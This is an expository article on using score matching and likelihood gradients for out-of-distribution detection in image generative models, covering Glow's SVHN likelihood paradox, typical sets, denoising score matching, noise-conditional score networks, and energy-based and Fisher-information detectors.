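# Score matching for out-of-distribution detection

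## Out-of-distribution detection and the gradient of the log-density

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a set of reference data. The reference data are called in-distribution, and an input from any other distribution is OOD. The problem arises because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, even if the input barely resembles the training data, and the answer often looks as confident as any other.

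Score matching trains a network to estimate the gradient of the log-density of a dataset. This gradient, called the score, is a vector with the same dimension as a data point. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, rely on networks that estimate the score at many levels of added noise. Since about 2020, several research groups have also used these networks to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, expecting the score to behave differently at inputs unlike the training data. Whether it does depends on the properties of high-dimensional densities and on what the training procedure constrains.

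### The task and its metrics

Detectors of this kind address the unsupervised form of the task. As Heng, Thiery and Soh define it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), whoever builds a detector for the pair "A vs B" may use only knowledge of A, the in-distribution data. There are no class labels and no examples of B. The detector reduces each input to one number, the detection statistic, and compares that number with a threshold. (Many papers call this number the "OOD score", which has nothing to do with the gradient.)

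The restriction to A is easy to break. ODIN, a 2017 detector that works on top of a classifier, has settings that its developers tuned on 1,000 held-out samples from each OOD set, as Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) point out in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Such samples are often unavailable in practice. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to find atypical brain development in medical scans, where the abnormalities vary widely and nobody can specify them beforehand.

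Papers usually report one or both of two metrics. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input. It requires no choice of threshold. Chance gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value near 0 means that the statistic separates the two sets well but in the wrong order. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It usually makes a detector look worse than AUROC does. If the statistic were Gaussian with unit variance on each set, an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a false positive rate of about 25%.

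Most of the experiments use small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same resolution, in a hundred other classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographed digits, also at 32 × 32 pixels. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which researchers crop and shrink to the size they need. With three colour values per pixel, a 32 × 32 image is a point in d = 3,072 dimensions.

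CIFAR-10 against SVHN looks like an easy pair because people can easily tell a frog from a house number. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD test, meaning that the two distributions are similar in kind. Both datasets show everyday things in similar colours and framing, and only the classes differ.

### Likelihood on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The obvious detection statistic is the density. A detector fits a generative model to the in-distribution data and rejects any input to which the model assigns a low density. Bishop proposed this in 1994, and the idea still had supporters in 2017.

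Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this approach with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that maps images to Gaussian noise, and its density can be computed exactly. They trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then measured each model's likelihoods on test images from its own dataset and from a foreign one. The foreign set for FashionMNIST was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Likelihoods are given in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by d, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

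| Glow trained on | Its training images | Test images, same dataset | Foreign test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The model, trained on CIFAR-10, assigns higher likelihood to SVHN's images of house numbers than to its own training images. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is more than one bit per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 dimensions. The geometric mean of the density is therefore about 2^3,300 times higher on SVHN, a difference too large to be explained by rounding error or chance.

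The histograms in the same paper show the whole of SVHN shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images don't explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same with PixelCNN, which models an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder, which models it through a set of hidden variables. A Glow model trained on CelebA also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and the two CIFAR sets a modestly higher one. The out-of-distribution images had the higher likelihood throughout training, so early stopping would not have helped.

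Diffusion models have the same defect. Their training maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Heng and colleagues used this bound, from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, to distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN and got an AUROC of 0.091. They computed the AUROC on the training sets of both datasets, which should have raised it if anything, since the model had been trained on those CIFAR-10 images.

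Nothing in the in-distribution data justifies reversing the rule to reject inputs with high likelihood, even though doing so would give an AUROC of 0.909 with CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set. The reversed rule also fails when the datasets are swapped. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

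They also looked for the cause in the flow's log-density, which is the sum of two terms. One is the Gaussian log-density of the noise vector to which the network maps the image, and the other is a volume term that measures how much the network stretches space around the image. The first term was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher log-density. For this restricted model, they derived an approximate expression for the difference in log-density between two datasets, which depends on where the datasets are centered, how much they vary, and how the model's log-density curves.

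A Gaussian model shows why variance would matter. If the model has covariance Σ, and a foreign dataset has the same mean but covariance S, the average log-density of the foreign data is a constant minus ½ tr(Σ⁻¹S), so the less the foreign data vary, the higher their likelihood. Under a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of smooth, low-contrast pictures close to the average CIFAR-10 image would have a higher average log-density than CIFAR-10.

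### The typical set

To get the probability of a region, we multiply density by volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more than the density. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is highest at the origin. The squared length of a sample, ‖x‖², is a sum of d independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 3,072, the squared length is 3,072 ± 78 and the length is 55.4 ± 0.7, so in practice no sample lands near the origin. The same result follows from geometry, because the volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r to the power d − 1 while the density falls as exp(−r²/2), and their product peaks at r = √(d − 1).

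*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) gives the concentration inequality in a form that is easy to use:

P( √(d(1 − ε)) < ‖x‖ < √(d(1 + ε)) ) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−dε²/8).

With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at least 95.7% of samples have a length between 52.6 and 58.1.

The region that holds nearly all the probability mass is the typical set, and it need not contain the densest point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, took over Shannon's definition. For a single input, x belongs to the typical set if −log p(x) lies within a small ε of the entropy H, which is the average of −log p over the distribution. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation τ the condition becomes

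½ | d − ‖x − μ‖²/τ² | ≤ ε,

which describes a shell of radius τ√d around the mean.

They conjectured that SVHN images also lie in a region of high density but negligible mass, like the centre of the Gaussian. Consistent with this, the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. The model trained on FashionMNIST likewise never generates an entirely black image, even though it gives that image the highest density of all the inputs they tried.

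The conjecture leads to a different detection statistic, |−log p(x) − H|, where H is estimated as the average of −log p over the training data. An input can now be flagged for being too likely. This test succeeded on several of the dataset pairs where plain likelihood had failed. But it was designed mainly for batches of inputs, and its reported results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of generative model. It also cannot detect a foreign distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) judged that nobody had yet made typicality work for single inputs from general distributions. The argument is still used, though, and *SCOPED* (2025) starts from it.

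The shell, in its pure Gaussian form, does not fully explain the SVHN result. The log-density at the centre of any Gaussian, whatever its covariance, exceeds that at a typical sample by d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, but the gap for Glow is 1.07 bits per dimension. The density that Glow learned must therefore have sharper peaks, relative to its typical level, than a Gaussian allows. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives a similar explanation, in which the model density is sharply peaked around a surface of "simpler" images with few degrees of freedom. The surface has so little volume that it holds almost no probability despite the peak. The paper proposes requiring both a high likelihood and a large local dimension of the surface that the model has learned.

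*Resultant* (2024) lists several alternative explanations, including the curvature that comes with invertible architectures and the visual complexity of the images. It notes that complexity cannot explain the problem when both datasets are equally complex, and concludes that the fundamental reasons remain unresolved. Part of the problem may be density itself, as the title of *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) indicates. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a smooth change of coordinates, such as a different brightness scale for the pixels, can change how images rank by density without making any image more or less anomalous.

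### The score

The score of a density p at a point x is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x).

The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. For an image, it is an array of the same shape that points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. For an isotropic Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the score is s(x) = −(x − μ)/τ², which points towards the mean and gets longer with distance from it. On the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the score has length 0 at the origin and about √d at a typical sample. In this case, the score's length separates the densest point from the typical set, provided that the detector treats too short a score as at least as suspicious as too long a score. Mahmood and colleagues built their detector on score lengths.

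Integrating the true score recovers the log-density up to a constant, so in principle the score contains no information that the density lacks. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, as the density does. If detectors work better with the score, the reason must be either that the gradient at a single point provides information that the density at that point does not, or that networks make different errors when estimating the two quantities.

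The score is attractive in practice because it needs no normalizing constant. A flexible model typically gives a positive function q(x) proportional to a density p(x) = q(x)/Z, where Z is the integral of q over the whole space. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, remarks that computing this integral numerically is practically impossible for almost any dimension above two. But log p(x) = log q(x) − log Z, and Z does not depend on x, so the gradient of log Z is zero and s(x) = ∇ log q(x). Flows need restricted architectures to give exact densities, while a network that outputs a score can have any architecture that returns an array of the right shape.

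The score discards additive constants in the log-density, which loses some information. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) considers a mixture πp₁ + (1 − π)p₂ of two distributions that do not overlap. Where p₁ is nonzero, the log-density is log π + log p₁, and taking the gradient removes log π. The score there is the same whether p₁ holds 99% of the data or a millionth of it. A detector that relies on the noise-free score at a point therefore cannot distinguish a major cluster from a tiny one.

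Statisticians also use "score" for the gradient of log p(x; θ) with respect to the parameters θ, rather than the data x. This gradient has one entry per parameter and measures how changing the model would alter the log-likelihood of fixed data. Hyvärinen, who borrowed the name for the gradient with respect to x, points out that the two differ only in sign when θ is a location parameter, so that p(x; θ) = p(x − θ). For a network with millions of weights, the two gradients have nothing practical in common.

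### Hyvärinen's objective

Let ŝ(x) denote the output of a model, and let s(x) be the true score of the data. The natural aim is to make the expected squared distance between them small:

J = ½ ∫ p(x) ‖ŝ(x) − s(x)‖² dx.

This looks hopeless, since nobody knows s. Hyvärinen showed that one can rewrite J so that s drops out. Start by expanding the square:

J = ½ ∫ p(x) ‖ŝ(x)‖² dx − ∫ p(x) s(x)·ŝ(x) dx + ½ ∫ p(x) ‖s(x)‖² dx.

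The last term does not involve the model, so training can ignore it. The first is an average over the data, which a sample can approximate. Only the middle term contains the unknown. Take one coordinate i of the dot product. Since sᵢ(x) is the derivative of log p(x) with respect to xᵢ, and the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function over the function itself, p(x)sᵢ(x) is simply ∂ᵢp(x). The middle term for this coordinate is therefore

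−∫ ∂ᵢp(x) ŝᵢ(x) dx,

and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to ŝ:

−∫ ∂ᵢp(x) ŝᵢ(x) dx = −(boundary term) + ∫ p(x) ∂ᵢŝᵢ(x) dx.

The boundary term is the value of p(x)ŝᵢ(x) at infinity, and it is zero if the product dies away there. Adding up the coordinates gives

J = E[ Σᵢ ∂ᵢŝᵢ(x) + ½ ‖ŝ(x)‖² ] + constant,

where the average runs over the data. Everything inside the brackets comes from the model.

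The conditions are mild. The data density must be differentiable, the expected squared lengths of both scores must be finite, and p(x)ŝ(x) must vanish at infinity. J is zero only at the true parameters if the model family also contains the true distribution, no two parameter settings give the same density, and the model density is positive everywhere. The estimate then converges to the true parameters as the sample grows, provided the optimizer finds the global minimum.

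A one-dimensional Gaussian shows what the two terms do. Suppose the data have variance v and the model has the right mean μ and an unknown precision m (the inverse of its variance). Its score is −m(x − μ), with derivative −m, so the objective is −m + ½m²v, which is minimized at the correct precision, m = 1/v. The squared-length term alone would drive m to zero, giving a flat density. The derivative term prevents this by favoring downward curvature. Together, the terms make the objective low when the log-density has small gradients at the data points and curves steeply downwards around each one. For a multivariate Gaussian, Hyvärinen's estimate coincides with the maximum likelihood estimate on every sample.

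The sum of derivatives is slow to compute for large networks. It is the trace of the score Jacobian, the matrix of all derivatives of the score, and each diagonal entry needs its own differentiation pass. One CIFAR-10 image therefore needs 3,072 passes at every training step. Song and Ermon describe two ways to avoid this. Denoising score matching adds noise to the data and needs no derivatives of the score. Sliced score matching replaces the trace with vᵀ(∇ŝ)v for a random direction v, which equals the trace on average. It takes around four times as much computation as denoising score matching, but it estimates the score of the original data rather than the noisy data.

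### Learning the score by denoising

The second method goes back to Vincent (2011), who showed that training a network to remove noise amounts to matching the score of a smoothed density. Take a clean data point x and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x̃. Write g(x̃ | x) for the density of this noisy point given the clean one. The noisy data as a whole then have the density

p(x̃; σ) = ∫ g(x̃ | x) p(x) dx,

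a blurred version of the data distribution, and its score is s(x̃, σ) = ∇ log p(x̃; σ). The aim is to match that. Expanding the square as before leaves one awkward term, the average of ŝ(x̃)·s(x̃, σ) over noisy data. But the density times its own score is its gradient, and one can carry the gradient inside the integral:

∫ ŝ(x̃)·∇p(x̃; σ) dx̃ = ∫∫ p(x) ŝ(x̃)·∇g(x̃ | x) dx dx̃ = ∫∫ p(x) g(x̃ | x) ŝ(x̃)·∇ log g(x̃ | x) dx dx̃.

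The right-hand side is an average over pairs of a clean and a noisy point, and the unknown score has given way to the gradient of log g, which is known exactly. For Gaussian noise it is −(x̃ − x)/σ². So, up to a constant, matching the score of the blurred distribution is the same as minimizing

½ E‖ ŝ(x̃) + (x̃ − x)/σ² ‖².

Denoising score matching is ordinary regression. The target is −(x̃ − x)/σ², the vector from the noisy point x̃ back to the clean point x, divided by the noise variance σ². The method requires neither a Jacobian nor integration by parts.

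It may seem odd that a network trained on these arrows learns anything about a density. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and each would supply a different arrow. Regression with squared error settles on the average of the targets given the input, so the best possible output is

s(x̃, σ) = ( E[x | x̃] − x̃ ) / σ².

Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula. The best estimate of the clean input, which is what a denoiser computes, is

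D(x, σ) = x + σ² s(x, σ),

where x now stands for whatever noisy input the network receives. A denoiser and a score network are the same object in different units. If the data themselves are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the blurred distribution has variance τ² + σ², its score is −x/(τ² + σ²), and the denoiser multiplies its input by τ²/(τ² + σ²). It shrinks the input a little when the noise is weak and almost to zero when the noise swamps the data.

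The network learns the score of the blurred data, which matches the score of the original distribution only when σ is small enough for the blur to be negligible.

### One network for many noise levels

Song and Ermon explain why choosing a very small σ fails, and their solution produced the networks that most of the detectors use.

Natural images probably occupy a thin, low-dimensional surface in pixel space. If so, the gradient of their log-density over the full pixel space is undefined. When Song and Ermon trained a network on CIFAR-10 with sliced score matching and no added noise, the loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. The loss converged when they added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to pixel values between 0 and 1, a change the eye can hardly detect.

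A little noise fixes that problem but does not fill the regions without data. The loss is an average over the data, so it does not constrain the learned score in those regions. Song and Ermon illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane, centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), with a fifth of the mass in one and four fifths in the other. The learned score is reliable only close to the two centres. Stronger noise spreads samples into the space between the clusters, but it makes the target blurrier. It also makes the score reflect the clusters' relative sizes, which the unblurred score does not, because the clusters' weights affect the gradient once they overlap.

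So they trained a single network at all levels at once. A noise-conditional score network (NCSN) takes the image and the noise level as inputs and returns ŝ(x, σ). Its loss at one level is the denoising objective,

ℓ(σ) = ½ E‖ ŝ(x̃, σ) + (x̃ − x)/σ² ‖²,

and the full loss is a weighted average over L levels,

(1/L) Σᵢ λ(σᵢ) ℓ(σᵢ), with λ(σ) = σ².

The weight is there because the targets differ enormously in size. The noise x̃ − x has a length of about σ√d, so the target has a length of about √d/σ, and its square is 10,000 times larger at σ = 0.01 than at σ = 1. Without a correction the smallest noise level would dominate training. Multiplying by σ² turns the loss at each level into

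σ² ℓ(σ) = ½ E‖ σŝ(x̃, σ) + ε ‖²,

where ε = (x̃ − x)/σ is standard Gaussian noise whatever the level. Song and Ermon had also observed that the length of a well-trained network's output is roughly proportional to 1/σ, which makes σ‖s(x, σ)‖, the scaled score norm, comparable between levels.

That proportionality is consistent with data lying on a thin surface. If the surface has k dimensions in a d-dimensional space, weak noise pushes a point off it in the other d − k directions, and the score points straight back. The scaled score norm at a noisy point is then about √(d − k), which doesn't depend on σ.

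In their experiments, Song and Ermon used ten noise levels, decreasing from σ = 1 to σ = 0.01 by a factor of about 1.7 at each step. Their aim was to generate images by starting from random noise and following the score through successively lower levels. When they restricted the same network to σ = 0.01, the method failed to produce reasonable images.

Diffusion models use a close relative of this loss. Their networks usually predict the noise ε itself, and comparison with the weighted loss above shows what this prediction is:

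ε(x, σ) = −σ s(x, σ).

Heng and colleagues use the relation in this form. One complication is that many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, so that the network receives ax + bε with a² + b² = 1. Dividing the input by a recovers a noisy image with noise level σ = b/a, and the noise prediction is the same in both conventions. Tweedie's formula then connects all the quantities from which detectors start:

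σ‖s(x, σ)‖ = ‖ε(x, σ)‖ = ‖D(x, σ) − x‖/σ.

The length of the scaled score, the length of the predicted noise, and the distance in units of σ that the denoiser moves its input are all equal. Papers that appear to measure different quantities are therefore sometimes measuring the same one.

### The network's output on OOD inputs

The theory above concerns the true score, or a network that has minimized the loss exactly, but an OOD detector evaluates the network on inputs where neither can be safely assumed. During training, every input is an in-distribution image plus noise. The loss weights errors by the density of such inputs, so where that density is practically zero, the network can output anything with almost no effect on the loss. Song and Ermon note, in discussing sampling, that the estimated score is inaccurate in regions without training data, and *Improved Techniques for Training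 Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) repeats the point. Image generation methods can be designed to work around this problem, but OOD detection depends on the network's output in those regions.

The true score of the blurred distribution is defined at an SVHN image, because Gaussian noise has nonzero density everywhere. But the output of a network trained on CIFAR-10 is an extrapolation there, and it depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training as well as on the data.

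With a finite training set, the denoising loss has an exact minimizer in closed form. The blurred distribution is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one on each training image, and the score is proportional to a weighted average of the vectors from the input to those images. When σ is small compared with the distances involved, the nearest training image gets all the weight, and the scaled score norm is the distance to that image divided by σ. Suppose an input differs from its nearest training image by 0.1 per colour value (root mean square, with values between 0 and 1). The distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so at σ = 0.01 the scaled score norm is about 550. This input would stand out from noisy training images, which give at most about 55.

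At σ = 0.01, an unseen CIFAR-10 image, such as a new photograph of a frog, is also far from all the training images, so the perfect solution would reject it along with the house number. A score network is useful for detection only because it does not reach that solution. It generalizes, returning roughly the same values on new in-distribution images as on the training images. The loss does not determine how far this generalization extends beyond the in-distribution data, including whether it reaches SVHN or CIFAR-100.

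Adding more noise reduces the problem but does not remove it at the noise levels of the original NCSN. The overlap between the distributions of noisy versions of two images depends only on the distance between the images divided by σ. For the pair above, this ratio is 550 at the lowest noise level and 5.5 at the highest, σ = 1, where the two distributions share less than 1% of their mass. They begin to overlap substantially when σ approaches the distance between the images, but at that level the differences that a detector needs are also fading.

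The same difficulty arises, to a lesser degree, when the network receives a clean image with a large declared σ. Its training inputs at noise level σ lie about σ√d from the images they came from. An image without added noise lies at distance zero, so even an in-distribution image is an unusual input for the network.

Likelihood models also extrapolate. The Glow model that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to in-distribution images had never trained on house numbers. Moving from the density to its gradient changes the quantity that the network extrapolates. No theorem guarantees that the gradient extrapolates better, or even that its norm is larger on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones, so both have to be tested by experiment.

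## Detectors that used likelihood gradients before score matching

Several groups measured the length of a likelihood gradient by differentiating a density model, or a network that could be interpreted as one, rather than training a network to output the score. The earliest of these detectors dates from 2016, two years before the SVHN result for Glow. The parameter-gradient detectors discussed below came after the first score-network detector (2020), but they belong with the older approach because they differentiate a likelihood model.

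### An energy function trained by denoising

An energy-based model is a network that maps an input to one number, the energy E(x), and defines the density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

Low energy means high density. Z is out of reach, as it usually is, but the score is simply −∇E(x), which backpropagation computes. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, used energies of the form

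E(x) = ½‖x − b‖² − h(x),

where b is a learned vector and h(x) is the sum of the outputs of a network's last layer. The network can be fully connected, recurrent or convolutional, depending on the data.

They avoided maximum likelihood, which would have required sampling from the model. Instead they defined a reconstruction function

f(x) = x − ∇E(x)

and trained it as a denoising autoencoder, so that f maps a noisy input back to the clean one. With a single hidden layer, f is an ordinary autoencoder whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. Its reconstruction error is

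‖x − f(x)‖² = ‖∇E(x)‖².

People had long used reconstruction error to find anomalies, reasoning informally that an autoencoder reproduces familiar inputs better. Here, the error is exactly the squared length of the energy gradient.

After training, ∇E(x) approximates −σ²s(x, σ) by Tweedie's formula, so the reconstruction error is about σ⁴‖s(x, σ)‖². Zhai and colleagues were therefore doing denoising score matching at one noise level, with a network whose output had to be the gradient of a single function. *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) describes their training the same way. This seems to conflict with Mahmood and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had explicitly used score matching for OOD detection.

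A trained model gives two detection statistics, the energy and the squared gradient norm. The second relies on the assumption that in-distribution inputs usually sit near local minima of the energy, where the gradient is close to zero. Zhai and colleagues noted one weakness: the gradient also vanishes at a local maximum of the energy, so the detector would accept an outlier there. They argued that in high dimensions an outlier is exponentially unlikely to land near a maximum. They may be right, but their argument does not cover flat regions and minor dips of the energy far from the data, where the gradient is also small. The assumption about local minima is also doubtful, because a typical sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian is far from the minimum.

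The experiments covered nine datasets, and in each the anomalies came from the same dataset as the normal data. On CIFAR-10, for example, one class was normal and the other nine supplied the outliers. Detectors were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With 30% outliers, the energy reached 0.878 on CIFAR-10 and the gradient norm 0.868, against 0.852 for the best competing method. On MNIST, the energy reached 0.969 and the gradient norm 0.954, against 0.951. These margins are modest, and the scores may make every method look better than it is, because a detector that accepts every image would get 0.82 if the normal images are the positive class.

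The energy had the higher F1 on eight of the nine datasets and was 0.001 lower on the other, Thyroid, a medical dataset with ten variables. Zhai and colleagues also selected seven outliers that looked much like the normal class from Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. All seven had small gradients, but the energy detected them all.

So in 2016 the density seemed the better statistic, and its gradient a reasonable substitute. But both classes in such a test come from the same collection of images and have similar contrast and detail, whereas the likelihood failures appeared between collections that differ in those respects. The experiments therefore could not show whether the gradient would work where the density fails. The energy was also not especially good by later standards. On KDDCUP, a benchmark of network-intrusion records, *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*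 reported an F1 0.199 higher for an energy trained without score matching.

### A density inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, did test across datasets. Their starting point is that a classifier already computes most of what a density model needs. For an input x, a classifier with K classes outputs K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), called logits, and turns them into class probabilities with the softmax function:

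p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

They read the same logits as an unnormalized joint density of inputs and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z. Summing over the labels gives

log p(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − log Z.

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) recovers the usual softmax, so the classifier is unchanged. The score follows by differentiation:

∇ log p(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) ∇fₖ(x),

an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities.

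Standard classifier training leaves this density undetermined, because adding the same number c(x) to every logit raises log p(x) by c(x) without changing the class probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore needed a separate term to train it. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) maximizes log p(y | x) + log p(x). Maximizing the first term is ordinary classifier training. For the second, training generates images from the model and adjusts the weights to raise log p at real images and lower it at generated ones. The generator starts from noise or an earlier generated image and takes 20 small steps along the gradient of log p(x), adding a little noise at each step. Training regularly diverged and had to be restarted with lower learning rates or stronger regularization.

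They tried log p(x) as a detection statistic and then proposed another, which they call approximate mass:

−‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖.

Higher values indicate an in-distribution input. The argument is that if an input has high density but lies outside the typical set, the density must fall off rapidly around it, so the gradient there should be large. By the same argument, the gradient should be smaller inside the typical set, since otherwise the region would not hold much mass.

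The results below are AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The column of blends uses interpolations between CIFAR-10 images.

| Model and statistic | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log-density | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient norm | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Glow, log-density | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
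| Glow, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Class-conditional Glow, log-density | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Class-conditional Glow, gradient norm | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

For JEM, the gradient norm beats the log-density on every out-of-distribution dataset, and its 0.82 on CIFAR-100 is high for a near-OOD test. But JEM was trained with CIFAR-10 labels, and its highest class probability did better than the gradient norm on SVHN and CIFAR-100. A plain classifier with no density training got 0.93 on SVHN from its highest class probability. Results from IGEBM, an older energy-based model, give weaker support for the gradient norm. It improved on the likelihood for SVHN (0.84 against 0.63) and slightly for CIFAR-100, but did worse on the blends and on CelebA.

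### Where the typical-set argument fails

The Glow rows are a problem for the argument. Grathwohl and colleagues found that for models with tractable likelihoods, such as Glow, the gradient statistic was anti-correlated with the likelihood and neither was reliable. Yet people had originally proposed the typical-set explanation for these models, so if the argument were right in general, the gradient statistic should have worked for them.

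The argument fails even for the standard Gaussian, whose score at x has length ‖x‖. This length is zero at the origin, where the argument predicts a long gradient, and it is smaller everywhere inside the shell of typical samples than on the shell. Approximate mass would therefore rank the origin as the most typical input.

*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against a closely related statistic. For a Gaussian with an unknown mean, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean has the same length as the score. A foreign distribution that always produces the origin gives a gradient of zero, so the gradient test misses it. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues detects it easily.

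The argument depends on a peak much narrower than the bulk of the distribution, with the out-of-distribution input on the slope of that peak. Suppose the model adds a small Gaussian bump of standard deviation 0.5 to a standard Gaussian, tall enough to dominate near its centre. An input at the typical distance from the bump's centre has a score of length √d/0.5, about 111, which is twice the length on the standard Gaussian's shell. SVHN images may lie on a similar slope under Glow, whose density is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian's, and that would explain the 0.95.

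Foreign data don't always have longer scores than the model's own samples. For a Gaussian model with covariance Σ and foreign data with the same mean but covariance S, the average squared length of the score is tr(Σ⁻²S) on the foreign data and tr(Σ⁻¹) on the model's own samples. If the foreign data vary less in every direction, their scores are shorter, and approximate mass accepts them more readily than the model's own samples. Averaging two independent samples halves the covariance and cuts the typical score length to about 71% of normal. This fits the results on the blends, where Glow's gradient norm got 0.27 and the class-conditional version's got 0.01. But it can't fully explain those results, because the same Gaussian would also assign the blends a clearly higher likelihood, and Glow's likelihood barely separated the blends from CIFAR-10.

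Giving Glow the class labels lowered its gradient AUROC on SVHN from 0.95 to 0.47 but barely changed its likelihood AUROC. Because the gradient statistic differs this much between two versions of one model, it probably depends on fine details of the learned function rather than on a general property of high-dimensional densities.

It may have worked better for JEM because of how JEM is trained. JEM's generator follows the gradient through regions where there are no data, and the loss lowers the density at generated images that are too probable. Glow's loss only evaluates the density at training images. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect, so this explanation is a guess.

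### Gradients with respect to the parameters

Other detectors differentiate log p(x; θ) with respect to the model's parameters θ. Training uses this same gradient, written here as g(x). *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) motivates its use for detection with linear regression, where an outlier influences the fitted line more than an ordinary point does. After training, the gradients of in-distribution inputs roughly cancel out. Training a CIFAR-10 model on one more CIFAR-10 image should change its weights little, whereas training it on an image of a house number might change them a lot.

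The parameter gradient has the advantage that, unlike the density and the score, it stays the same when the data are re-expressed in new coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that depends on the input but not on θ. The logarithm turns this factor into an added term, and differentiating with respect to θ removes it. To check how large the term can be, Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value. The log-likelihood shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image, compared with a gap of 1.07 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

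The plain length of g(x) has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on the units of the parameters. If a network stores a weight at ten times the size and divides by ten when using it, the corresponding entry of g shrinks by ten, although the model is the same. The remedy comes from a 1948 test by the statistician C. R. Rao. It uses the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradient over samples from the model:

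F = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ], y drawn from the model.

Rao's statistic is g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x). It divides out the usual size of each entry and takes account of correlations between entries, so rescaling a parameter has no effect. If θ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter. (Statisticians call this the score test, after their own use of the word.)

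For a Gaussian whose only free parameter is its mean μ, g(x) = Σ⁻¹(x − μ) and F = Σ⁻¹, so Rao's statistic is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which equals −2 log p(x) up to an additive constant. In this family, the normalized gradient therefore ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood does and fails on the same ones. If it does better in a deep model, the improvement must come from parameters other than the mean.

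F is too large to compute for a deep model. The Glow model used by Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes. F may also have no inverse, because different weights can define the same density. The two papers differ mainly in what they use instead of F.

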